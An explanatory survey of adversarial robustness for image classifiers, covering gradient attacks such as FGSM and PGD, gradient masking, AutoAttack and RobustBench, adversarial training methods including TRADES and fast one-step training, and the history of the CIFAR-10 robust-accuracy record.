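# Adversarial training and model quantization as defences for neural network robustness: what they achieve and where they fail

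## What is an adversarial input, and how is robustness measured?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. In the best-known cases, an attacker changes the colour values of a photograph by amounts a person would hardly notice, and a neural network that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered copy, often with high confidence. Adversarial training, the best established of the many proposed defences, trains the network on adversarial examples made against it. Quantization restricts a network's inputs or internal numbers to a small set of values, normally to save memory and computing time, and some researchers have hoped that the rounding would also remove small perturbations. How robust either defence appears depends heavily on what the attacker is allowed to do and how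 hard the tester tries to break it.

The problem is older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli (*Wild Patterns*, 2017) trace it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a linear filter while keeping it readable. In work first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, 2017) used gradients to get malicious PDF files past detectors. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013) then found adversarial examples for every deep image classifier they tried. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014) introduced a fast way to make these examples and proposed an explanation of why they exist.

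### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers, x. CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network turns these numbers into one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

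The loss measures how wrong the network's output is. The usual loss is cross-entropy, L = −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. It is close to zero when p is close to 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights (how fast the loss changes as each weight changes) and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the input, and changes the input to increase the loss. Backpropagation computes both gradients, so the attack needs no tools beyond those used in training.

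It is less obvious why tiny changes should be enough. Goodfellow and colleagues answered with the simplest kind of classifier, one that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and picks one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. Take 784 inputs, the number of pixels in a 28 × 28 image from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. Let the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.05, and let some image have a score of 2. The attacker may move each pixel by at most ε = 0.1, a tenth of its range. The best plan is to lower every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.1 and raise every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.1. Each pixel then takes only 0.005 off the score on average, but all of them push the same way:

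784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92

The score drops from 2 to −1.92 and the label flips, although no single pixel has moved far.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If the attacker chose the direction of each pixel's change by coin toss, the changes would mostly cancel out, and with weights all of size 0.05 the typical shift in the score would be √784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.14. The shift from aligned changes grows with the number of pixels, while the shift from random ones grows only with the square root of that number, so the gap widens as images get larger. Trained classifiers show this difference too. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell 3s from 7s, and the worst-case perturbation with ε = 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to MNIST digits that people could hardly read them. A classifier still got about half of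 them right, but none of the adversarial versions, which were much less distorted.

The arithmetic in this account is exact for linear models, but it is less clear how far the account applies to deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that real networks are less linear along the direction of a gradient attack than along random directions, which contradicts the assumption that they are nearly linear there. For deep networks, it is better to treat the account as the idea behind an attack that happens to work very well.

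### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that a claim without a threat model is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). For a malware detector, the only error that matters may be classifying a malicious program as harmless.

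For images, researchers usually limit the change by a distance. Write δ for the perturbation, the list of differences between the altered input and the original, and ε for the perturbation budget. Two distances dominate the literature:

- L-infinity: the largest single change, max |δᵢ|, must not exceed ε.
- L2: the ordinary straight-line distance, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²), must not exceed ε.

Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so L-infinity budgets are written as fractions such as 8/255, which allows every value to change by up to 8 steps. L-infinity and L2 limits allow quite different attacks. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 produces an L2 distance of about 1.74. Under the common L2 budget of 0.5, an attacker could change every value by only about 2.3/255, or change a single value by half its range.

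Neither distance is a good model of a real attacker. Someone disguising a malicious program only needs the altered file to run, whether or not it resembles the original. Carlini and colleagues concede this but defend small-distance budgets because they are precise enough to test against, and because a network that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats. Passing these tests is much weaker evidence that a network will withstand those threats.

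Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the network's output probabilities or just the final label. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing in the white-box setting and assuming that the attacker also knows how the defence works. The reasoning comes from cryptography, where designers expect the method to leak and keep only a replaceable key secret.

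In a transfer attack, an attacker without access to the target network builds adversarial examples on another network and uses them against the target. In a version described by Biggio and colleagues, the attacker collects similar data, labels it by querying the target, and trains a surrogate on the result. Transfer attacks work because different networks tend to make the same mistakes, though how often they do varies a lot. When Szegedy and colleagues tested one small MNIST network on adversarial examples made for another, it misclassified 20.3% of them. When they swapped the two networks' roles, the rate was 6.6%. Random noise with a larger average distortion fooled neither network.

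### Two gradient attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here y is the correct label, ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and sign keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1. Every value therefore moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. On the linear classifier above, FGSM produces exactly the worst-case perturbation. On a deep network it only approximates this perturbation, because the gradient at x describes the loss only near x, but the approximation is often good enough. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM made a maxout network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

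Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. Its update rule is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which brings the result back inside the budget. For an L-infinity budget this is simple clipping: any value that has drifted more than ε from the original goes back to the limit, and anything below 0 or above 1 goes to 0 or 1. Suppose ε is 8/255, α is 2/255 and the attacker takes ten steps from the original image. A pixel that gets the same push every time reaches its limit after four steps and stays there, while the later steps can still reverse pixels that went the wrong way at first. For an L2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself and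 the projection shrinks δ to length ε if it has grown too long. Testers often start PGD from a random point within the budget and repeat it several times, in case one starting point leads to a dead end.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that other attacks relying on gradients alone would not find much better solutions than PGD. They had some evidence for this. When they started PGD from 100,000 random points for each of five images per dataset, the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. The conjecture held up reasonably well for networks trained the way theirs were, but not for many other defences.

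### Why a measured score can only be too high

Robust accuracy, in the strict sense, is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, note that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which makes it impractical for networks of useful size. Testers therefore run an attack and count the inputs that the network still classifies correctly.

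That count gives only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A successful attack produces an adversarial example that anyone can check, but a failed attack may have missed one that exists. Say a network classifies 850 of 1,000 test images correctly and PGD fools it on 300 of those. Its measured robust accuracy is 55%. A better attack might fool it on another 100 and lower the figure to 45%, but no later attack can undo the first 300 successes. Certified robustness, a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the output on a given input, provides a lower bound, though often a very loose one.

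Tests can overstate robustness by far more when a defence spoils the gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the established term gradient masking for a defence that lacks useful gradients for generating adversarial examples. The adversarial examples still exist, but the attacker can't find them by the usual means. For example, a function that rounds its input is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and FGSM adds ε × 0 to every pixel, which changes nothing. Very large scores can mask gradients unintentionally. As the probability of the correct class approaches 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero, and at the limited precision of computer arithmetic it becomes exactly zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free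 Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 model with this problem. Dividing all its scores by a constant left its decisions unchanged but allowed PGD to work, and the measured robustness fell.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Attacks tailored to each defence broke six of the seven completely and one partly. They also listed five symptoms that a tester can look for:

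- One-step attacks beat iterative ones. PGD should do at least as well as FGSM, so if it does worse, it is probably getting stuck.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones. The white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
- Accuracy stays above zero under an unlimited budget. An attacker who may change every pixel by any amount can turn a cat into a picture of a truck, so a surviving image means that the attack is broken.
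- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not bring more successes.

Any of these is good reason to distrust a result, but their absence proves little. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might miss cases. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that researchers had begun to treat it as conclusive, particularly for defences that add random noise to the network. Masking can also occur in well-regarded methods. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, cites a 2025 finding by Li and colleagues that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some training settings.

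### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Much of the early trouble came from researchers choosing and tuning the attacks against their own defences. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to take those choices away. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, each only on the images that the previous ones failed to break:

1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss. APGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at fixed points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stalled, it halves the step and restarts from the best point so far.
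2. APGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The other attacks search for the greatest damage within the budget.
4. Square Attack, a black-box attack that tries random changes, up to 5,000 per image, and uses no gradients.

The DLR loss deals with oversized scores. In its basic form, it divides the gap between the correct class's score and the best rival's by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by a thousand leaves this ratio unchanged, so inflating a network's scores cannot make it look more robust. Square Attack covers cases where gradients are useless for some other reason.

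Croce and Hein ran the set of attacks on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten percentage points. They recommended it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

RobustBench is the public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, and *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes it as the most widely used benchmark of its kind. Its L-infinity budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and 4/255 on ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs). Its L2 budget on both CIFAR datasets is 0.5. Attackers have full white-box access. If another attack reduces a model's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard also shows the lower accuracy.

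Croce and colleagues' leaderboard accepts only networks that have gradients that are not generally zero, give the same output each time for the same input, and do not run an optimization procedure while classifying. They give input quantization as an example of what the first rule excludes, because quantization makes gradient attacks useless and no standard substitute works reliably across such defences. This seems a sensible rule for a leaderboard, but anyone who wants to know whether input quantization works has to look elsewhere.

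AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even for the models that qualify. It cut one model's published robust accuracy from 52.4% to 18.5%, but Square Attack had done suspiciously well compared with the gradient attacks, which is one of the symptoms above. Croce and colleagues reran Square Attack with 30 random restarts and got 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the white-box attacks achieved.

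Cases that bad appear to be rare among leaderboard models, at least for L-infinity budgets. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) compared AutoAttack with the best result that a large pool of newer attacks found for each image, over a range of budgets. On the paper's index, where 100% means matching that best result throughout, AutoAttack scored between 98.3% and 99.9% on 30 robust models under L-infinity. Under L2, its lowest score was 93.7%.

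Their larger complaint is that robustness is measured at a single budget. Robust accuracy at 8/255 is one point on a curve that starts at clean accuracy, the score on unaltered images, and falls to zero as ε grows. The curves of two models can cross, so their ranking can depend on ε. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places in the L-infinity ranking.

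## How does adversarial training work?

Adversarial training attacks each image within the training loop, using the current weights, and then adjusts those weights to lower the loss on the altered copy. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM in 2014. Most later work builds on the version by Mądry and colleagues, who expressed the goal as an optimization problem and then looked for an attack strong enough to solve it.

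### The min-max objective

The problem is to find the weights θ that achieve

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of perturbations within the budget, and E is the average over images x and their labels y. The inner part is an attack that finds the most damaging perturbation for fixed weights. The outer part is training, which chooses the weights that minimise this worst-case damage. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

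A good solution to this objective comes with a guarantee. If the inner maximum for an image is below log 2 (about 0.693), the correct class keeps a probability above one half under every allowed perturbation, so no attack within the budget, including any not yet invented, can change the predicted label. However, the guarantee requires the true maximum, which nobody can compute for a large network, and a low loss on the training images does not ensure a low loss on new ones.

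### One training step

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 and seven PGD steps of 2/255. One training step then runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images, say 128 of them.
2. Move each image to a random point within its budget.
3. Hold the weights fixed and run the seven PGD steps on each image.
4. Give the resulting images their original labels, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and update the weights once.
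5. Throw the altered images away and draw the next batch.

The attack has to start afresh each time because the weights keep changing, and the worst perturbation for an earlier version of the network may be harmless to the current one. Seven steps can move a pixel value by 14/255, nearly the whole width of the allowed range from −8/255 to 8/255. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times per batch, since every image gets a new random start the next time it comes up. In this basic form, the unaltered images are used only as starting points for the attack, not to update the weights. The seven extra gradient computations make training several times slower.

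In experiments, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training, as long as the network was large enough. Small networks sometimes predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training on the same network produced a good classifier. A robust classifier has to keep its decision boundary at least ε away from every image, which can require a much more complicated boundary than just separating the images.

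### Danskin's theorem and its limits

Step 4 needs justification. Training should reduce the worst-case loss, φ(θ) = max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y). The update treats the worst δ as a constant, even though it changes with the weights.

Danskin's theorem, a result from 1967, justifies this under certain conditions. Suppose that the loss has a continuous gradient in the weights, that the set of allowed perturbations is closed and bounded, and that exactly one perturbation δ* reaches the maximum. Then

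∇φ(θ) = ∇L(θ, x + δ*, y), with both gradients taken with respect to θ and δ* held fixed.

A one-dimensional example shows why. Let g(θ, δ) = θδ − δ²/2, with δ between −1 and 1 and θ somewhere inside that range. For a given θ, g is largest at δ = θ, so its maximum value is φ(θ) = θ²/2, which has slope θ. Differentiating g with respect to θ while holding δ fixed gives δ, which also equals θ at the maximum. The two slopes match because g is flat in the δ direction at its maximum, so the shift in the best δ as θ changes adds nothing to the slope.

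Real networks do not meet these conditions. Their usual components have kinks where the gradient jumps, though Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land on one. Ties, where several perturbations produce the same worst-case loss, are a more serious problem. Mądry and colleagues stated, as a corollary of the theorem, that the gradient at any worst-case perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample to this claim.

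The problem can occur with just two weights and two perturbations that tie for the highest loss, at 1. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is (1, 0) at one perturbation and (−1, 1) at the other, and both losses are linear over a short step. Moving the weights by 0.1 against (1, 0) lowers the first loss to 0.9 but raises the second to 1.1, so the worst case gets worse. A smaller step still raises the second loss. Moving by 0.1 × (−1, −2) lowers both losses to 0.9, but finding that direction requires both gradients. The faulty proof shows that moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss and infers that moving against it must lower it. That inference holds where the worst-case loss is smooth, but the maximum of several functions can have a V-shaped crease, where moving in either of two opposite directions raises it.

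Latorre and colleagues proposed a method, Danskin's Descent Direction, that takes all the worst cases into account. In practice, according to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), it collects a finite set of adversarial examples for each input and uses them to approximate the steepest direction. On CIFAR-10, it raised robustness faster than PGD training early on and was more stable. But PGD training still did better on networks with standard components (ReLU units and batch normalization), and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why. The flaw in the proof has therefore mattered little in practice so far.

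PGD finds only a local maximum, and Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) point out in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply in that case. To get around this, Mądry and colleagues apply the theorem to a small region around the perturbation PGD found, within which that perturbation is the worst case. This supports the much weaker conclusion that the update makes the network better against the example PGD found, and does not cover the rest of the perturbation budget. A poor inner solution can even stop training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a case in which the wrong inner point produces an update direction of zero, so the weights do not move although the worst-case loss could still fall.

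With PGD, a low training loss also no longer guarantees that the network is robust. The loss at the perturbation PGD finds can be lower than the true maximum but never higher, so a low training loss may mean that the network has become robust or that PGD has stopped finding its weaknesses.

### The linear case, solved exactly

For a linear classifier the inner maximum has a formula, and the effect of adversarial training on the weights is plain to see. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and define the margin as m = y(w·x + b), which is positive when the classifier is right. The logistic loss, cross-entropy for two classes, is log(1 + e^(−m)). It falls as the margin grows, so the attacker wants the margin as small as possible. The best attack, as before, moves every input by ε against its weight, and each such move takes ε|wᵢ| off the margin:

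worst-case loss = log(1 + exp(−(m − ε‖w‖₁)))

The L1 norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. (The formula ignores the limits of the pixel range.) In the earlier example, the 784 weights of size 0.05 give a norm of 39.2. The attack with ε = 0.1 lowered the score from 2 to −1.92, which raises the loss from 0.127 to 2.057.

Adversarial training therefore penalises the classifier by ε for every unit of weight it uses. If the inputs are centred to run from −0.5 to 0.5, a unit of positive weight on input i adds y·xᵢ to the margin, and the attack subtracts ε. For the 784 inputs to reach a combined margin of 2, y·xᵢ must average about 0.051. This is less than the ε of 0.1, so under attack a typical one of these inputs reduces the margin.

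A classifier that puts a weight of 4 on a single input with y·xᵢ = 0.5 also has a margin of 2 and a clean loss of 0.127. But its norm is only 4, so the attacker can remove just 0.4 from the margin, and the worst-case loss is 0.184, compared with 2.057 for the first classifier. The two classifiers have the same loss on unaltered data, but adversarial training strongly favours the second. In general, a gradient step on the worst-case loss changes a positive weight in proportion to y·xᵢ − ε, so weights on inputs that carry less than ε of evidence shrink towards zero. Those inputs still carry some information, so a robust linear classifier can lose clean accuracy by ignoring them.

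Adversarial training resembles adding an L1 penalty to the loss to keep weights small, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out a difference. In adversarial training, the penalty is inside the loss, where it reduces the margin. It fades once the classifier is confident even under attack, because the loss is then nearly flat. An ordinary L1 penalty keeps pushing the weights towards zero however well the classifier does.

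Something similar can happen in a deep network. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their robust MNIST network used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. The layer made three copies of the image, each with a different brightness threshold below which everything became zero. When they tried to build the same features in by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test image.

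### TRADES

The min-max objective puts all its weight on the attacked images and, apart from ε, offers no way to say how much clean accuracy one is prepared to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced a loss that does. They begin by splitting the robust error, the share of inputs an attacker can get wrong, into two parts:

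robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of inputs that the network misclassifies without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, where an attacker can push them across. TRADES, their training method, replaces both with smooth quantities that gradient descent can reduce. In its usual form the loss is

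L(p(x), y) + β · max over x′ of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

where p(x) is the list of class probabilities the network gives for the clean image x, and x′ ranges over all images within the budget. The KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are equal. (Zhang and colleagues write the weight β as 1/λ.)

The cross-entropy term depends only on the clean image and its label, and rewards accuracy. The KL term compares the network's outputs on the clean and attacked images, and pushes the decision boundary away from the data. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 under attack. The cross-entropy term is −log 0.9 = 0.105 and the KL divergence is 0.226. With β = 6 the total is 1.463, nearly all of it from the KL term. With β = 1 the total is 0.332. Mądry's loss for the same image is −log 0.6 = 0.511,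 which doesn't depend on the network's output on the clean image.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the choice of β with a toy problem. Points are spread evenly along a line, which is divided into strips of width ε with alternating labels. The most accurate classifier gets every point right, but an attacker with budget ε can change its prediction on every point. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, but no attack can make it worse. Increasing β shifts the preference from the accurate classifier towards the constant one.

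On CIFAR-10 the effect is less extreme. With a ResNet-18, a standard mid-sized image network, raising β from 1 to 5 increased accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 44.68% to 50.64% and lowered clean accuracy from 87.01% to 81.72%. Lowering β to 0.1 gave 91.31% clean accuracy but only 26.53% under attack.

TRADES also differs from Mądry's method in how it treats images that the network already misclassifies. Mądry's objective trains the network to give the attacked copy the correct label, whereas the KL term trains it to match its output for the clean image, even if that output is wrong, and leaves the correction to the cross-entropy term. Because the KL term doesn't use the label, it can also be applied to unlabelled images. The inner attack changes too, searching for the x′ whose output differs most from p(x) rather than the one with the highest loss on the label. The divergence is at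 its minimum when x′ = x, so its gradient there is zero and an attack that started from the clean image would not move. Zhang and colleagues therefore start it from a copy of the image with a little random noise.

In the TRADES paper's comparison on a larger network, Mądry's method had 87.30% clean accuracy and 47.04% accuracy under 20-step PGD. TRADES had 84.92% and 56.61% with β = 6, and 88.64% and 49.14% with β = 1. With β = 1, TRADES beats Mądry's method on both measures, so it does more than exchange clean accuracy for robustness. However, the gradient masking already noted in TRADES could inflate its PGD scores.

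### One-step training

The obvious way to reduce the computation in adversarial training is to replace the PGD attack with a single FGSM step, but for years this did not work. When Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples, it classified 95.1% of FGSM-altered test images correctly and 0.0% of PGD-altered ones. It classified only 90.3% of unaltered images correctly, so the FGSM perturbations were helping it. Researchers call this label leaking, because FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and the network can learn to recognise the label from the perturbation.

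Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that a small change was enough to rescue the method: start from a random point within the budget, take one step of size α, and clip. They took the hint from "free" adversarial training, a slower method that carries the perturbation from one batch over to the next. An old perturbation is hardly a sensible starting point for new images, so they suspected that it helped merely by not being zero. They tested their CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts:

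| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random point | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random point | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random point | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven PGD steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Wong and colleagues describe one-step training as no less effective than PGD training. It matched the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published, and it reached 45% in about six minutes on one graphics card. But their own PGD run, with the same speed-ups, scored more than four points higher. They also checked that weak attacks had not made the networks look more robust than they were. On MNIST networks small enough for exact verification, one-step training gave a proven robust accuracy of 96.8% at ε = 0.1, against 96.7% for PGD training.

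### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the table are examples of what Wong and colleagues called catastrophic overfitting. After a period of normal training, accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to nearly zero, while accuracy against the one-step attack stays high or even rises. The training loss does not reveal the collapse. *SORA* (2026) notes that this mostly, but not only, affects one-step training. To limit the damage, Wong and colleagues measured PGD accuracy on a few training images and stopped training when it fell. The two failed settings then reached 38.86% and 40.38%, well below the runs that never collapsed.

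Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the collapse more closely than earlier work. In plain FGSM training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (one pass through the training data). Pan then saved the weights more often and found that most of the fall took about 75 batches. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Over the same interval, the cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack dropped from 0.82 to 0.00, so the one-step attack no longer pointed in a useful direction. From then on, the network was in effect training on clean images. The collapse did not show up under a three-step PGD attack, where measured robust accuracy rose to 86%.

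Single-step adversarial training can cause gradient masking. A single gradient step finds the perturbation that maximises the loss only if the loss is nearly linear across the allowed perturbation range. Training can therefore lower the loss either by making the network robust or by curving the loss surface so that the step goes in the wrong direction.

Researchers agree less on why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought the training examples had to cover the whole budget, whereas plain FGSM moves almost every value by exactly ε. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) concluded that this variety was not crucial. They argued that a random start helps because it makes the final perturbation shorter on average, and a linear approximation works better over a short distance. Both explanations fit the failure at a step size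 of 16/255, since a step of twice the budget pushes every value to the limit wherever it started. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion's explanation also predicts that the random start will stop working when the budget itself is large. This happened at ε = 16/255, where one-step training with a random start reached 22.24% accuracy under PGD, compared with 30.65% for PGD training.

Their own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty when the gradients at neighbouring points disagree, which keeps the loss closer to linear. Many others have followed. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained more than twenty methods with the same networks, data and schedule, three times each. Their CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack at 8/255 include:

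| Method | Main idea | Robust accuracy (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | One step from the original image | 37.28 ± 0.30% |
| FGSM-RS | Random start | 43.09 ± 5.33% |
| N-FGSM | Starting noise that may exceed the budget | 47.77 ± 0.41% |
| GradAlign | Penalty on gradients that disagree | 47.99 ± 0.62% |
| ELLE | Penalty on a loss that is not locally linear | 32.46 ± 25.27% |
| FGSM-PGI | Start from perturbations found earlier in training | 49.89 ± 0.08% |
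| LIET | Removal of label information | 49.99 ± 0.15% |
| PGD | Multi-step attack | 44.33 ± 0.08% |
| PGD with averaged weights | Multi-step attack, running average of the weights | 50.49 ± 0.15% |

The best one-step methods come within about half a point of the best PGD version, in less than half the time. However, for every run, Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy on held-out images, so a run that collapsed late still gets the score it had before the collapse. Plain FGSM's 37.28% therefore doesn't show that it avoided collapse. Selecting by PGD accuracy can also fail to find a robust model. ELLE averaged 50.74% under ten-step PGD, but the huge spread in its AutoAttack results suggests that at least one of its three runs was robust to PGD and little else.

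Recent work has looked for causes of the collapse beyond the shape of the loss. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that during the collapse the network almost completely forgets features that several classes share, though this forgetting could as easily be a result of the collapse as its cause. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger pattern. Here the trigger would be the one-step perturbation. The comparison fits well with label leaking and with the network that did better on FGSM images than on clean ones.

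Pan asks instead why training does not recover, and compares the current weights with a running average over roughly the last five epochs. Even as the current weights collapsed, the average held 44–46% accuracy under PGD. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness. Because the loss differs so little, gradient descent has almost no incentive to move the weights back. This convincingly explains why the network stays collapsed, but it explains less well why the network leaves the robust region in the first place, which Pan attributes largely to random drift.

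One remedy for collapse during training is to reset the weights to their average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best. Pan combined this with a one-step method that penalises differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without resets and none of four did with them. The runs with resets averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, about level with the best PGD version in Pan and Yao's comparison. On CIFAR-100 the method reached 27.15%, slightly ahead of PGD's 26.90%, but the reset never triggered there, so that result came from the one-step method alone.

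The evidence for the reset is thin. It triggered in only one of the four CIFAR-10 runs, and Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. Timing also matters a great deal. With the threshold at ten points instead of eight, the same run reset one epoch later and ended at 7.94%. The reset also fails for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts with the weights, even though Pan made the diagnosis in that setting. One run of the underlying method collapsed without warning, as its PGD accuracy on the held-out images stayed high while its robustness on the test set disappeared.

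## How much robustness has adversarial training achieved?

Adversarial training has raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, from 44% in 2017 to about 75% in 2025. The undefended network on RobustBench, which was trained in the ordinary way, classifies 94.78% of clean test images correctly but 0.0% of those attacked at this budget.

Most networks in this record are WideResNets, convolutional networks named for their depth and width. WideResNet-70-16 is 70 layers deep and 16 times as wide as the basic design. The 2025 record belongs to a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into small patches and processes each one using information from all the others. Wu, Song and colleagues trained it and tested it with AutoAttack in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), but RobustBench does not list the network.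 The other figures below are RobustBench's best known robust accuracies.

| Year | What was new | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra photographs and a larger network | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
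| 2021 | 100 million generated images instead of extra photographs | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million images from a better generator | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images, longer training | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | Vision transformer | ViT-L/2 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Neither of the two published figures above 73.71% is a convincing record. MeanSparse, an add-on to the 73.71% network, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to it cut the figure to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* still ranks MeanSparse first because it uses only AutoAttack results. As of April 2026, no RobustBench entry had a best known robust accuracy above 73.71%.

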